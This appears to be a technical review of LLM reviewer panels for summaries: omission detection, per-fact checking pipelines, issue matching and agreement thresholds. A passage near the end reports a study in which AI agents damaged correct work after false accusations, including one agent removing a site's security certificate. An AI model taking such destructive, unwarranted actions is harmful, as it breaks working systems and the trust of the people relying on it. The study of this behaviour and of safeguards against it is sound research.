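All eight designs used one GPT-family model without reasoning. Two of them, rerun with a Gemini-family model, scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The Gemini judge that scored completeness flagged 19% to 21% of single notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. Both model families were therefore worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, but the failure on single notes was partly specific to the GPT-family model.

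### Why better prompts and more votes did little

An explicit instruction to report omissions is worth including, but even with it the judge did little better than chance at telling the two copies of a note apart. Composo's own judge had an instruction not to count omissions as errors, and deleting it did not improve paired discrimination (0.518 before, 0.505 after). Explicitly telling the judge to report omissions raised paired discrimination to 0.556 and the share of flawed notes flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%.

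The researchers also tried GEPA, an optimisation method in which a model repeatedly reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the same judge.

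Asking eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of only 0.036. This doesn't rule out larger gains from other ways of using several reviewers, because all eight calls used the same model and prompt, and the researchers combined their overall verdicts. Combining verdicts reduces random variation but can't correct a weakness that all eight calls share.

If a panel lists individual issues and one reviewer in three notices the missing caveat, the caveat goes on the list of contested issues. In an average of three scores, it might make almost no difference. Different models may also overlook different facts. The experiment is a good reason not to expect much from copies of one model answering the same open question, but it doesn't test a panel of different models that list omissions.

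### Turning omissions into presence checks

The solution that worked was to replace "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact, which gives the reviewer specific content to look for. For the drug trial summary, one question would be "Does the summary state that the results hold only for patients under 65?"

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in separate steps:

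1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. In one test it listed an average of 39 per note.
2. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note states each fact fully, partly or not at all. It doesn't see the grades, which might influence how hard it looks.
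4. A further call looks again for each fact that seems to be absent. It can reverse the verdict only by quoting a passage that a program then finds in the note.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The last rule, about critical facts, caught more omissions than a threshold on average coverage because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes averaged 0.953 for coverage, compared with 0.929 for notes with an omission. On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, the threshold caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

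Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. On those test consultations, a judge that scored the whole note had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list of facts raised this to 0.634, and letting it reason as well raised it to 0.699. A simpler pipeline that judged separately whether each fact was present or absent reached 0.786. A reviewer that receives a checklist but gives only an overall opinion therefore loses much of the checklist's benefit.

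The other successful method uses a single call. Its prompt, which came from an early GEPA run, has the model list the important facts, check whether the note includes each one, and then check the note's claims against the transcript. The prompt did poorly when the model had no room to reason. With a large reasoning budget, the model gave most clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged every note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times and took the majority verdict.

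The two methods compare as follows on the full evaluation set:

| | Per-fact pipeline | Single structured call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Basis for a flag | a named critical fact | a score below 10 |
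| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single call caught significantly more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, but with more than twice the false-alarm rate. Making it stricter by flagging only scores below 9 didn't help, because detection fell to 14.3%, with 0.9% false alarms. The pipeline is more useful for a procedure that compares and debates issues, since each of its flags names a missing fact. The single call's prompt also asks for a list of omissions, but its flagging rule uses only the score.

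Individual runs of the single call caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%. A majority vote over three runs caught slightly fewer of these notes and kept the false-alarm rate at the low end of that range.

The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content, because an invented finding doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so it can't replace a check for false statements. A complete review has to check the source against the text for omissions and the text against the source for false statements, as the single call does.

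The pipeline resembles the method used to build the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript, and this could have inflated its results on omissions. However, a cruder per-fact checker that shares none of the pipeline's prompts reached a paired discrimination of 0.817 on omissions, so the advantage doesn't depend on the exact wording of those prompts. But that checker also flagged almost every clean note, because it looked for about 62 facts per consultation regardless of their importance.

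The detection rates come from notes with exactly one planted error, and the researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed fault. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. After the researchers reset its threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with 5.2% false alarms. Anyone using these methods would have to set the threshold using their own texts.

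### Facts that survive elsewhere

In 57 of the test pairs, the main statement of a fact was missing, but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single call flagged four. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving statement was under a different heading. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's reasoning about the diagnosis.

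It is debatable whether a fact that belongs in the examination section has been omitted if it appears elsewhere in the note. Someone who reads the whole note can still find it, so a checker that searches the whole note is right to mark it as present. But a doctor who reads only the examination section will miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but they have not tested this. Reviewers would also need to know whether a fact has to appear in a particular section. Otherwise, one may report an omission that another considers a false alarm.

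### Disagreement about what matters

A false date is an error even if it doesn't matter to anyone, but an omission is an error only if the text should have included the missing fact, and reviewers can disagree about that. For example, on the consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote themselves, human-written lists of the facts a note must contain averaged 24.1 facts, while a model given the same transcripts listed an average of 42.4.

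The researchers measured this kind of disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two models graded the importance of 171 details without written criteria. They agreed on 66%, but kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement because both models used the same grades so often. The disagreement was also lopsided, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting.

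A written rubric considerably improved agreement between graders. The grader asks first whether the error could change what a clinician does, then whether it removes a safeguard, and then whether it materially weakens the record. If two grades seem to fit equally well, the grader picks the lower one. With this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. The rubric may not account for the whole increase, because the two experiments used different models and different sets of details. In a comparison closer to the original one, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56.

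The grade given to a missing fact strongly affects whether leaving it out counts as an error. When the pipeline also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. Even the critical grades were open to dispute. A physician on the research team reviewed ten facts that had triggered a flag and initially considered only one of them critical. After seeing the pipeline's grades and more context, the physician agreed that six were critical and considered all ten medically relevant.

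These graders had the same details in front of them, but reviewers who are asked an open question must first choose which omissions to mention. Suppose a summary leaves out ten facts of similar importance, and each reviewer names three at random. The chance that a second reviewer also names a given omission is 30%. With three reviewers, about half of the omissions each one names would remain contested because neither of the others named them, even though all of them are missing from the summary.

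Lack of agreement among reviewers is therefore weaker evidence against a reported omission than against an alleged false statement. If reviewers agree on what is missing but not on whether it matters, rereading the source won't settle the dispute. They need shared criteria for importance, and ideally a shared list of facts to check.

### SummQ's quiz

SummQ's quiz provides something close to a shared list. Wang and colleagues have models write 30 questions from the source document, ten each of multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer. The examinee then answers them from the summary alone. If a question is about the age limit in the drug trial, a summary that omits it should lead to a wrong or missing answer. The failed question goes back to the summary writers as feedback, without having to pass the agreement count or vote that a reviewer's issue does.

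The summary reviewers also receive the questions, and their instructions define good coverage by the facts needed to answer them. This should make the reviewers more likely to look for the same omissions, but it also means they tend to miss omissions that the questions don't cover. In the first cycle, the questions came mainly from the beginning and end of the document, but by the third they were spread more evenly.

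A correct answer doesn't prove that the summary contains the fact. The examinee has to answer every question, even when the summary doesn't say, because its prompt offers no such option. By guessing, it would get five true-or-false questions and two or three multiple-choice questions right on average. It might also answer from memory if the film is well known. Adding an "unanswerable" option and requiring a quotation from the summary would make the test stricter.

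Wang and colleagues tested the quiz by removing it and measuring ROUGE-1 on the MENSA film scripts. The score fell by 5.00 points, from 39.30 to 34.30, with one agent per component, and by 2.09 points, from 41.58 to 39.49, with three. The quiz may matter less when there are more reviewers to notice omissions, but the larger version also has more writers, which could explain the smaller drop.

The test removed the quiz writers, the quiz reviewers and the examinee together, so it can't show whether the effect came from answering questions using the summary or from showing those questions to the summary reviewers. The summary writers also received less feedback overall. A drop in ROUGE doesn't measure how many omissions the quiz found. To isolate the examinee's effect, an experiment would have to keep the questions in the reviewers' prompts, remove only the examinee, and count how many known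 omissions each version corrects.

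## Deciding whether two reviewers raised the same issue

To count how many reviewers raised an issue, SummQ must recognise the same fault in differently worded comments, but its algorithm leaves out this step. Comparing the comments word for word would almost never find agreement, so nearly every issue would go to debate. The SummQ appendix includes a prompt that tells a model to merge feedback on agreed issues and remove redundancy, but this prompt is meant for issues already identified as agreed. If it ran before the count, the merged text would no longer show how many reviewers had raised each issue.

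*Auditing AI peer reviewers* notes that two reviewers with the same overall detection rate may catch the same errors or entirely different ones, so detection rates don't show whether two reviewers raised the same issue.

### From comments to groups

The missing step has four parts:

1. Split each reviewer's comments into claims that each allege one fault, and merge any that the same reviewer repeats.
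2. Compare each claim with the other reviewers' claims and decide which pairs match.
3. Group the matching claims.
4. Count the different reviewers in each group.

If Aᵢ is reviewer i's list of claims and g is a group, the number of reviewers behind the group is

s(g) = |{ i : Aᵢ ∩ g ≠ ∅ }|

The group is an agreed issue if s(g) ≥ 2 and a contested issue if s(g) = 1. A reviewer who objects to the same dosage in two places counts only once.

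Counting mentions instead of reviewers would be badly misleading, because models often repeat themselves. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) describes a system that reads a research paper before submission and tries to anticipate reviewers' criticisms. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 512 criticisms for each of ten papers. Of these 5,120 criticisms, 1,265 matched an issue that human reviewers had raised, but they covered only 80 of the 178 human issues, or about 16 criticisms per covered issue. When the system rejected near-duplicates and kept generating until it again had 512 criticisms per paper, it covered 140 issues, even though the share of criticisms that matched a human issue fell from 24.7% to 20.4%.

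### Three comments about one dosage

Suppose the drug trial summary also says that patients took "50 mg twice a day", while the report says 50 mg once a day. All three reviewers notice:

| Reviewer | Comment | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report says once a day, not twice. | frequency |
| 2 | The daily dose should be 50 mg, not 100 mg. | daily total |
| 3 | The dosage does not match the report. | none |

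A strict match requires two comments to describe the same fault at the same level of detail. None of these comments match that closely, so they count as three contested issues. A loose match also allows one comment to be broader or more specific than another, which makes them one agreed issue raised by three reviewers.

With strict matching, the reviewers debate the same error three times and may reach different verdicts, for example by discarding Reviewer 3's comment as too vague. Loose matching accepts the error without a vote, which is better here, but it would also accept a false alarm if all three reviewers had misread the report.

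The choice also affects measured precision. Suppose the procedure accepts all three dosage comments and one false alarm. If each comment counts as an issue, three of the four accepted issues are real and precision is 75%. If the three dosage comments count as one issue, one of the two accepted issues is real and precision is 50% for the same comments.

A cut-off can also fall between strict and loose. A prompt in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) has GPT-4 match comments using a scale from "somewhat related" to "identical". Anyone using such a scale has to decide how closely related two comments must be to count as the same issue.

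### Chains and conflicting corrections

Loose matches can link comments about different issues in a chain. Suppose Reviewer 2 instead complains that the summary leaves out a lower dose for patients with kidney disease. Reviewer 3's vague comment about the dosage loosely matches both this complaint and Reviewer 1's comment about the frequency. A program that groups all linked comments would put the three together, although the wrong frequency and the missing kidney dose are separate faults. The writers might then correct one and overlook the other. And if the report doesn't mention a kidney dose, Reviewer 2's complaint is a false alarm, but it becomes part of an agreed issue and skips the vote.

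One remedy, used by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, is to have a model re-examine any group that links more than two claims and split it if it covers more than one issue. In the example, this separates the frequency from the kidney dose, but Reviewer 3's comment still has to be assigned to one of them. The fault it joins becomes an agreed issue, and the other remains contested. A comment that fits several faults is therefore weak support for any one of them.

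Matching only on the passage causes a different problem. One reviewer might say the dose should be 50 mg once a day, and another that it should be 25 mg twice a day. They agree that the sentence is wrong, but at least one of their corrections must be wrong too. If the procedure counts this as agreement, the writers receive two incompatible instructions without being told which to follow. In *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in model-written text, a model combines overlapping annotations only if they refer to the same underlying issue.

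Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, divided each review comment into a target, a criticism and the evidence for it. Two reviewers who both object to Figure 2, one because it lacks error bars and the other because of its colours, share a target but not a criticism. On 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human reviewers' comments when only the target had to match, but 46.3% when the criticism had to match too.

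### How well models match issues

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments, then used it to compare 65,704 pairs. It classified 92.7% of the test pairs correctly, recognising 61 of the 70 true matches (87.1%) and rejecting 91 of the 94 other pairs (96.8%).

Even at those error rates, many accepted matches could be false, because most pairs of issues in a real review don't match. If three reviewers list ten issues each, there are 300 pairs of issues from different reviewers. If ten of these pairs are true matches, the model would accept about nine of them, plus about nine of the other 290. About half the accepted matches would then be false, and each false match could turn two contested issues into one agreed issue that skips the vote. The real rate of false matches may well be lower, because a complaint about a date is easy to tell from one about a hospital.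 The test result is also based on only three errors.

Kim and colleagues adjusted their totals for the model's mistakes with the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here p is the share of pairs the model accepts, sensitivity is the share of true matches it recognises, specificity is the share of non-matches it rejects, and π is the estimated share of true matches. In the example, p is 18/300, or 6%, and the corrected estimate π is about 3.3%, or ten pairs. The correction estimates how many pairs are true matches without identifying them, so it is useful for a study of overlap but not for a procedure that has to act on each issue.

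The choice of model can greatly change how many issues count as matched. Parsa and Rezaei had a model estimate the probability that a generated criticism and a human reviewer's issue expressed the same concern, and counted a match at 0.70 or higher. At that threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 660 of 45,568 pairs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted eight. The two models agreed on over 98% of the pairs because both rejected nearly all of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. The generated criticisms covered about 74% of the 178 human issues according to Sol, but DeepSeek's eight matches could cover at most eight issues, less than 5%.

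DeepSeek appears to have had its own prompt, so the gap may not come from the models alone. Either way, a score of 0.70 meant different things for the two matchers. Anyone who changes the matcher needs to reset the threshold using hand-labelled pairs.

Parsa and Rezaei also found that, of 160 groups of generated criticisms, 41 matched more than one human issue and 70 matched none. They interpret this as a sign that some groups were wrongly merged and others wrongly split, although a group that matches no human issue may also contain a valid concern that the reviewers missed. Grouping did little harm to their system, which needs only one good comment per concern. The best possible choice of one criticism per group covered 75.5% of the human issues, weighted by seriousness, compared with 79.3% for the best choice without groups. But in a procedure that counts reviewers, a wrong merge also makes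 reviewers appear to agree when they raised different issues.

### The study of repeated critiques

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) gives a more detailed matching rule and tests it more thoroughly. It measures how often reviewers of the same paper repeat one another, using about 510,000 reviews from three machine-learning conferences and five journal sources.

GPT-6 Luna first lists the claims in each review, where a claim is one problem that needs one fix. For every claim, it copies up to 30 words from the review and adds a short paraphrase. In a separate call, it sorts all the claims about a paper, first by the part of the paper they concern and then by criticism. Two claims belong together only if one fix or reply would answer both. Complaints about two different missing comparisons therefore stay separate, even though both concern the choice of comparisons. A group can contain at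 most one claim from each review, and when it is unclear whether two claims match, the model has to keep them separate.

Luna missed few criticisms when extracting claims. Its quotations overlapped with 96.7% of the 1,930 criticisms in a set of Nature-family journal reviews divided by hand into separate criticisms, and with 94.2% of 168 weaknesses that experts had marked in conference reviews. This test was lenient, because five consecutive shared words counted as an overlap. Luna also split 30% of the Nature-family criticisms into more than one claim, which could hide agreement between two reviewers if it splits their comments differently.

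Gusev could not check the grouping against human judgements, because no public dataset has suitable labels. Instead, three other models grouped the same claims, and their majority decision on each pair served as the reference. Across 507 papers, Luna found 1,148 of the majority's 1,464 matches and added 226 that the majority rejected. Its precision was therefore 83.6% and its recall 78.4%. But these figures only measure agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes as Luna.

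Similar wording seemed to have little effect on how Luna matched claims. When models rewrote pairs of human conference reviews but kept their points, the measured overlap rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Reviews of different papers had almost no overlap (0.1% to 0.2%), so Luna rarely merged unrelated claims. That test didn't measure how often Luna merged similar but distinct claims about the same paper, which are harder to tell apart.

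When each of the four models extracted and grouped its own claims, average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%. These results are far closer together than the counts of 660 and eight matches. Gusev asked the models to group claims by a clear rule with examples, not to give a probability, which may partly explain this. But the models' results on individual papers still differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, so the count for one text may be unreliable even if the average is reliable.

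With this method, Gusev found that overlap between reviews at the conference ICLR, measured as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, rose from 12.0% for 2026 to 21.3% for 2027. In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-generated overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper.

### Matching rules for a review panel

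For a panel of LLM reviewers, the safest approach is to compare the passage, the alleged fault and the proposed correction. Reviewers would have to suggest a correction for each issue. The system could then treat pairs of comments as follows:

| Comparison | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Same fault, same correction | both say "once a day, not twice" | one issue, two reviewers |
| Same passage, incompatible corrections | "50 mg once a day" and "25 mg twice a day" | two contested issues, debated together |
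| Same passage, different faults | wrong dosage and wrong number of patients | two separate issues |
| Different passages, same correction | the wrong dosage appears in two places | one issue, two reviewers |

When a summary omits something, reviewers have no passage in it to quote, so they would need to quote the source passage that the summary should have covered.

A system could also use both strict and loose matching. Only strict matches would count towards the agreement threshold, while loosely matching comments would go to debate as a single item. The reviewers would then debate the dosage once instead of three times, and a vague comment could not turn a contested issue into an agreed one. However, this rule would send more real errors to a vote that might reject them, and none of these studies tested it.

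Each group should keep its members' original wording, because Parsa and Rezaei found that splitting reviews into short claims sometimes removed names, qualifiers or causes. Choosing one criticism to represent a group is also risky, because in 49.2% of the groups that matched a human issue, only one criticism captured it. When models chose the representatives without seeing the human reviews, weighted coverage was 40% to 44%, compared with 75.5% for the best possible choices.

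A person should also check a sample of accepted matches for wrong merges, and a separate sample of near misses for matches the model overlooked. Checking random pairs would waste effort, because only about 1% of the pairs in Gusev's test were matches, so 200 random pairs would contain about two matches.

Studies should report results under both strict and loose matching, because the matching rule can change the level of agreement far more than it changes the difference between two sets of reviews. When Gusev counted any two claims about the same part of a paper as a match, overlap at ICLR was 33.6% for 2026 and 44.0% for 2027, two to three times as high as under the main rule. But the increase between the two years was similar, at 10.4 percentage points compared with 9.3 under the main rule. In human reviews from NeurIPS, Liu and colleagues found that a second committee repeated 11.9% of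 claims under strict matching and 34.3% under loose matching.

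## What requiring two reviewers does to precision and recall

Once a system has matched the reviewers' comments, it can count how many reviewers raised each issue. Requiring at least two removes most false alarms, because independent reviewers seldom make the same unfounded complaint, but it also holds back every real error that only one reviewer noticed.

### The formula and a worked case

Suppose each of n reviewers raises a given issue with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that a particular group of j reviewers raises it and the rest do not is qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) ways to choose j reviewers from n, so the chance that at least k of them raise the issue is

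P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

For a threshold of two in a panel of three, this is 3q²(1 − q) + q³.

Now take an invented text with 20 real errors and 100 correct statements. Each of three reviewers flags any real error with probability 0.6 and any correct statement with probability 0.1. At least two of them flag a real error with probability 0.648, and a correct statement with probability 0.028. On average, the text divides as follows:

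| Reviewers who flag it | Real errors | Correct statements | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.32 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Two | 8.64 | 2.7 | 76% |
| One | 5.76 | 24.3 | 19% |
| None | 1.28 | 72.9 | – |

The first two rows are the agreed issues, with 12.96 real errors and 2.8 false alarms. The third row is the contested issues. Different rules for accepting issues give these results:

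| Rule | Real errors accepted | False alarms accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 12.00 | 10.0 | 55% | 60% |
| Any of three reviewers | 18.72 | 27.1 | 41% | 94% |
| At least two of three | 12.96 | 2.8 | 82% | 65% |
| All three | 4.32 | 0.1 | 98% | 22% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree improves both precision and recall over a single reviewer, though most of the gain is in precision. The contested issues include nearly a third of the real errors, but also about four false alarms for each real error. A debate that judged every contested issue correctly would raise recall to 94% and precision to 87%.

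Agreement is powerful here because reviewers flag real errors so much more often than correct statements. If p is the chance that a reviewer flags a real error and f the chance that it flags a correct statement, each additional reviewer who raises an issue multiplies the odds that it is real by

p(1 − f) / [f(1 − p)]

In the worked case, this factor is 13.5. The odds are 0.24 to 1 for an issue supported by one reviewer, 3.2 to 1 with two and 43.2 to 1 with three.

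Precision also depends on how many errors the text contains. If the text had 2 real errors instead of 20, and the same 100 correct statements, the agreed issues would contain on average 1.3 real errors and 2.8 false alarms. Recall would still be 65%, but precision would fall from 82% to 32%. Tests on texts full of planted errors therefore make a threshold look more precise than it would be on good writing.

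### Larger and weaker panels

A threshold of two becomes more lenient as the panel grows, because more reviewers have a chance to supply the second vote. With the same text and the same kind of reviewer, it gives these results:

| Panel size | Real errors accepted | False alarms accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 88% | 36% |
| 3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 18.3 | 8.1 | 69% | 91% |
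| 9 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 47% | nearly 100% |

With nine reviewers, a threshold of four would give a precision of 96% and a recall of 90%, both higher than when two out of three reviewers must agree. Extra reviewers therefore help only if the threshold rises with their number, and SummQ's threshold does not.

In a panel of three, two reviewers are also a majority. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when an odd panel that decides by majority gains two members. If gₙ(q) is the chance that a majority of n reviewers flags an item, then

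g₂ₘ₊₃(q) − g₂ₘ₊₁(q) = C(2m + 1, m) qᵐ⁺¹ (1 − q)ᵐ⁺¹ (2q − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so a larger panel flags an item more often if each reviewer flags it more than half the time, and less often if each flags it less than half the time. In the worked case, the chance of flagging a real error rises from 0.6 with one reviewer to 0.648 with three and 0.683 with five, while the chance of flagging a correct statement falls from 0.1 to 0.028 and then 0.009.

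Many real reviewers find fewer than half of the errors, and requiring a majority of such reviewers to agree lowers recall. Claude Opus 4.6 found 27% of the planted errors when Song had it review texts in fresh sessions. If three such reviewers were independent, requiring at least two of them to find an error would lower recall to 18%.

A later comparison by Song shows the effect with two actual reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 of these in common, and both missed 65. Requiring agreement would give a recall of 23%, while accepting every issue that either raised would give 57%. Independent reviewers with the same totals would have shared only about 24 errors, so these two tended to notice the same ones. The comparison used the best of three Claude runs. The other two found 37 and 29 errors, so recall would usually be lower under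 either rule.

The formula also assumes that all reviewers are equally good, but in practice they can differ widely. Suppose three reviewers independently find 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors. Requiring at least two of them to agree would catch 29% of the errors, less than half of what the best reviewer finds alone. A threshold that counts every reviewer equally can discard many errors that only the best reviewer finds.

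If the system instead accepts every issue any reviewer raises, adding reviewers can only raise recall. In the worked case, recall is 60% with one reviewer, 84% with two and 94% with three. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for contradictions in research papers, where the second review usually added the most detections and the sixth still added some. But those results cover only detection, and a system that accepts every issue also accepts every reviewer's false alarms.

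### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. Let c_M be the cost of missing a real error, c_F the cost of accepting a false alarm, and r the share of issues in a group that are real. Accepting the whole group is cheaper than rejecting it if

r × c_M > (1 − r) × c_F

In the worked case, accepting all contested issues catches 5.76 more real errors but adds 24.3 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Rejecting the issues that exactly two reviewers raised would make sense only if a miss were less than 0.31 times as bad. A threshold of two is the best fixed rule between those ratios. Debate is an alternative to a fixed rule, but it has drawbacks and makes mistakes of its own.

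The harm from a false alarm depends on who acts on it. A person who reads a list of suspected errors may lose a minute checking a false one, but a model that revises the text may change a statement that was right.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents damage correct work after a false accusation. They built 365 tasks, mostly involving files, code and online services. In every scored run, the work was correct before a message or document blamed it for a later problem. The accusation did not name a fix. The agent could see evidence that supported the work, but not the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. The researchers then replayed events that depended on the work and counted how many failed.

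Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement was available but removed the certificate from the site's configuration, which cut off secure connections.

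These rates probably overstate the risk in a text review, because a model revising a summary can check most complaints against the source. But even in runs where Claude Sonnet 5 made full use of the available evidence, it damaged the work 8% of the time.

Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. Instructing them to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. A program that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed them reduced it to 11.9%. A similar rule requiring the summary writers to cite a passage from the source before each correction would make false alarms less harmful, so the system could use a lower agreement threshold.

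Building these costs into the threshold is safer than describing them to the reviewers. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) had models estimate the chance that a code change would fail. Adding a decision policy to the prompt changed their estimates, even though the evidence about the code was the same. When the same threshold was applied afterwards, estimates made under equal costs led to lower losses than those made under a cost setting of 10 in all four reviewer systems. If reviewers already exaggerate their doubts because misses are costly, a low threshold counts the cost of misses twice.

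### Thresholds that worked in experiments

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of one. They had a model check each mathematical proof several times and rejected the proof if any check found an error. On 300 human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, performance improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting made almost no difference. They explain that a single check often misses a subtle error, so a majority of checks rarely finds it, whereas capable models seldom report errors in a sound proof.

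Weaker models do object to sound proofs. The researchers examined proofs that human graders had marked as correct but a more elaborate version of the method had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the graders had missed, nine pointed to minor faults and two were baseless. Of 20 rejections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless. A threshold of one therefore needs reviewers that raise few false alarms.

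Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, looked for the best threshold in a panel of 14 models that judged whether AI-written feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but individual models typically rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject feedback, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

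That is clearly better than requiring a majority, but it is still a weak filter. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these rates imply that nearly two thirds of the feedback the panel rejected was valid. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number, and the best number could differ for another panel or task.

In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) split cancer research summaries into individual facts and had five models from different developers judge independently whether the source supported each one. Human experts judged a sample of 631 original and deliberately altered facts. The panel agreed best with the experts when at least four of the five models had to accept a fact (Cohen's kappa of 0.67).

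Those votes accept facts instead of flagging errors. If four of the five models must accept a fact, two that withhold acceptance are enough to reject it, which resembles an agreement threshold of two in a panel of five reviewers. However, all five models had to judge every fact, whereas reviewers who list errors choose what to mention, so a reviewer that doesn't flag a statement may never have checked it.

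The experts are also an uncertain standard, because agreement among them was only 0.43 on the scientific summaries, similar to the 0.40 among the models. The study calculates its hallucination rates with a different rule, counting a fact as a hallucination when at least three models reject it. The study therefore supports trying a threshold of two with five models, but doesn't show that that threshold finds the most errors.

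In all three experiments, the best rule let a minority of the panel reject an item. This makes sense if models overlook errors more often than they object to correct content. In a panel of three, a minority is a single reviewer, so the results are a reason to take contested issues seriously. However, the models in these experiments judged specific items, and this may produce fewer false alarms than an open search for faults.

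Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested a panel-like setup with three votes by having models check each of 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, running the full check three times and flagging a requirement if any run flagged it gave higher balanced accuracy than dividing the requirements among three agents. But 37% of the checks involved a defect, far more than in practice, so the same rule would have lower precision on ordinary memos.

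Choosing a threshold from data also requires a good list of the real errors. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), every code-review tool tested had an overall precision below 20%, but only complaints that matched a known change to the code counted as correct. Such figures can be misleading. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents had a precision of about 7% against the bugs that maintainers had fixed, but a panel of models judged about 85% of the agents' findings to be valid. Someone who treated all unmatched findings as false alarms would set the threshold too high and discard real errors.

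A high agreement threshold does not guarantee that an issue is real. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for software vulnerabilities in which ten reviewers unanimously endorsed a flaw that did not exist, and a single practical test refuted it.

### Whether issues raised by one reviewer are less often right

In the worked case, 82% of agreed issues are real, compared with 19% of contested ones. That gap follows from the assumed probabilities, so it has to be tested on actual reviews.

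Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* (2026) describes a code-review tool built on the same idea. The tool sends code to several models, by default Claude, GPT and Gemini, and groups the issues they raise by location and category. It then sorts the issues by whether all the models, at least two or only one raised them. Its example configuration sets the consensus threshold to two. Unlike SummQ, the tool shows every issue to a developer, who decides what to do.

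The tool's creator found that issues raised by every model were almost always worth fixing, but a comment from just one model was sometimes the most valuable. The article gives no count of how many issues in each group were right, so this is useful experience but not a measurement of precision.

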